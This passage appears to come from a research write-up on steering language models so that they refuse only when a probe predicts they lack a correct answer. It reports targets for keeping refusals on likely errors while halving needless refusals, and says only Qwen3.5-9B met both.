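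They also tried steering only when a probe predicted that the model had no right answer available. They aimed to keep at least 80% of the extra refusals on uncertain errors while at least halving the refusals on questions the model had answered correctly. Of the three models, only Qwen3.5-9B met both targets.
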